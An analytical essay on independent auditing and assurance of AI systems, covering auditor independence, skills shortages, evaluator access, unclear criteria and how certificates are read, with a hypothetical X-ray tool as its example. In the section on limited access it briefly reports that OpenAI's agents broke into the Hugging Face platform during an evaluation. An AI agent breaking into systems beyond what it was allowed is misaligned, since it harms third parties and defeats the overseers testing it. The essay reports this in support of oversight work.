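Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have each agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The minimum internal standards for technical controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start before the companies have finished writing those standards. The auditors could use the month to object to weak standards, but if they help write them, they will later be judging some of their own work. The companies have not set a deadline for finishing an audit.

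### The accountants' and underwriters' scheme

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification for AI. The two organisations, which sell the certification, describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

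In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. AIUC-1 certification combines an audit of controls with technical tests of AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Repeating the tests is a clear improvement on a single certificate, but a company that updates its agent every week would release about 13 versions between rounds.

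An underwriter that insures the agents it certifies could also have better incentives than an ordinary assessor, because it loses money when it approves a bad one. The incentive is weaker if the underwriter transfers most of the risk to other insurers, or if it relaxes its standards to sell more policies.

### Assessors who depend on their clients

Assessors who want to be hired again have a reason to please the companies they assess. Desai points out that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships and submit to independent quality review. Her example is convincing, even though she runs Schellman, which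 sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that exclude less established rivals.

A few lenient assessors can make a pass much weaker evidence that a tool is good. Suppose the hospital thinks a tool is equally likely to miss 1% of collapsed lungs or just over 5%. As before, an honest pass on the 181-case test makes it about 95% sure that the tool misses only 1%. Now suppose that one assessor in four passes everything. If makers choose assessors at random, a pass makes the hospital only 77% sure. If the makers of bad tools know which assessors are lenient and always hire them, every bad tool passes, and a pass leaves the hospital back at about 50% unless it knows who wrote the report and how strict they are.

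The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors protect their reputations, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the fear of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

The evidence is better for changing who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI systems are harder to measure than smoke, so auditors would still make mistakes,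 but the experiment supports paying them from a shared fund rather than having each company hire its own, as under the accord.

### Too few qualified people

Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and records. Few people have both kinds of expertise, so the obvious remedy for now is a mixed team.

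Imperial College London found that British defence and security organisations hire outside assurers partly because they lack skilled staff themselves, and that skills gaps also limit what the assurers can supply. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to use independent external evaluators for the riskiest models, but may proceed without them if they search and find nobody suitable.

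Britain's promised skills framework and California's standards are meant to produce more qualified assessors and make them easier to recognise. Registration might reduce the number of assessors at first, and strict independence rules could reduce it further, since many of the people who understand the most capable models have worked for the companies that make them. A regulator could accept former employees after a waiting period, just as certifiers already require a waiting period after advisory work.

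### Limited access

An assessor who sees only the finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

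Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the access of an employee, and says developers committed to such access in September 2026. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims and publish what they find. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is preparing to do this work itself. The proposal still fits the engineering definition of assurance well, because it starts from a claim that evidence could refute.

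The drawback is that evaluators who spend a year beside a company's staff may come to share the staff's view of the risks. The company could rotate the evaluators or have a separate body judge their findings.

Ordinary products need less access than this. According to Wiggin (2025), the British roadmap's consortium was to consider either technical tools that give auditors access or government-backed guidelines on sharing information. The makers of the X-ray tool could install a locked copy at a laboratory, which would run it on secret images without seeing the model's weights. The laboratory could then answer most questions about misses and false alarms, but none about how the makers chose their training images.

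### Missing criteria

A 2021 New York City law shows the risk of poorly defining the scope of required audits. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the results from 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so nobody can tell how many of the other 373 broke it. The Center for Democracy and Technology also considers the law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

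Criteria can also be unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell what a pass means without knowing what the reviewers looked for. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish its framework for voluntary reviews of the most capable models.

People may use the same word but apply different standards. Partnership on AI and Resaro give the example of "explainability". Engineers may supply a picture showing which parts of an image influenced the model, while managers expect reasons they could give to the person affected. An assessor can help the two groups agree on a measurement but should not decide alone what result is good enough. Hospitals could agree on limits such as the X-ray tool's 5% and publish them, so that different laboratories test against the same figures.

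### Reports that read as guarantees

Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants reports to explain their scope, their limits and what the assessor left out. Suppose the laboratory's report on the invented tool contains this summary:

> Version 4.2 missed three of 181 collapsed lungs on X-rays from the main department of one hospital. We did not test portable machines, X-rays of children, or how radiologists use the flags.

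A salesperson could reduce this to "independently assured" without lying, so the hospital should ask for the report itself. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers and others who have a reason to see them, so getting one can take some effort. If the makers refuse, the hospital should treat the certificate as weak evidence.

The laboratory can make the certificate harder to misuse by printing the version number and the tested conditions on it, and by stating that it lapses when the makers change the model. The laboratory could also keep a public list of current certificates, so a hospital offered version 4.3 can see that nobody outside the company has tested that version.
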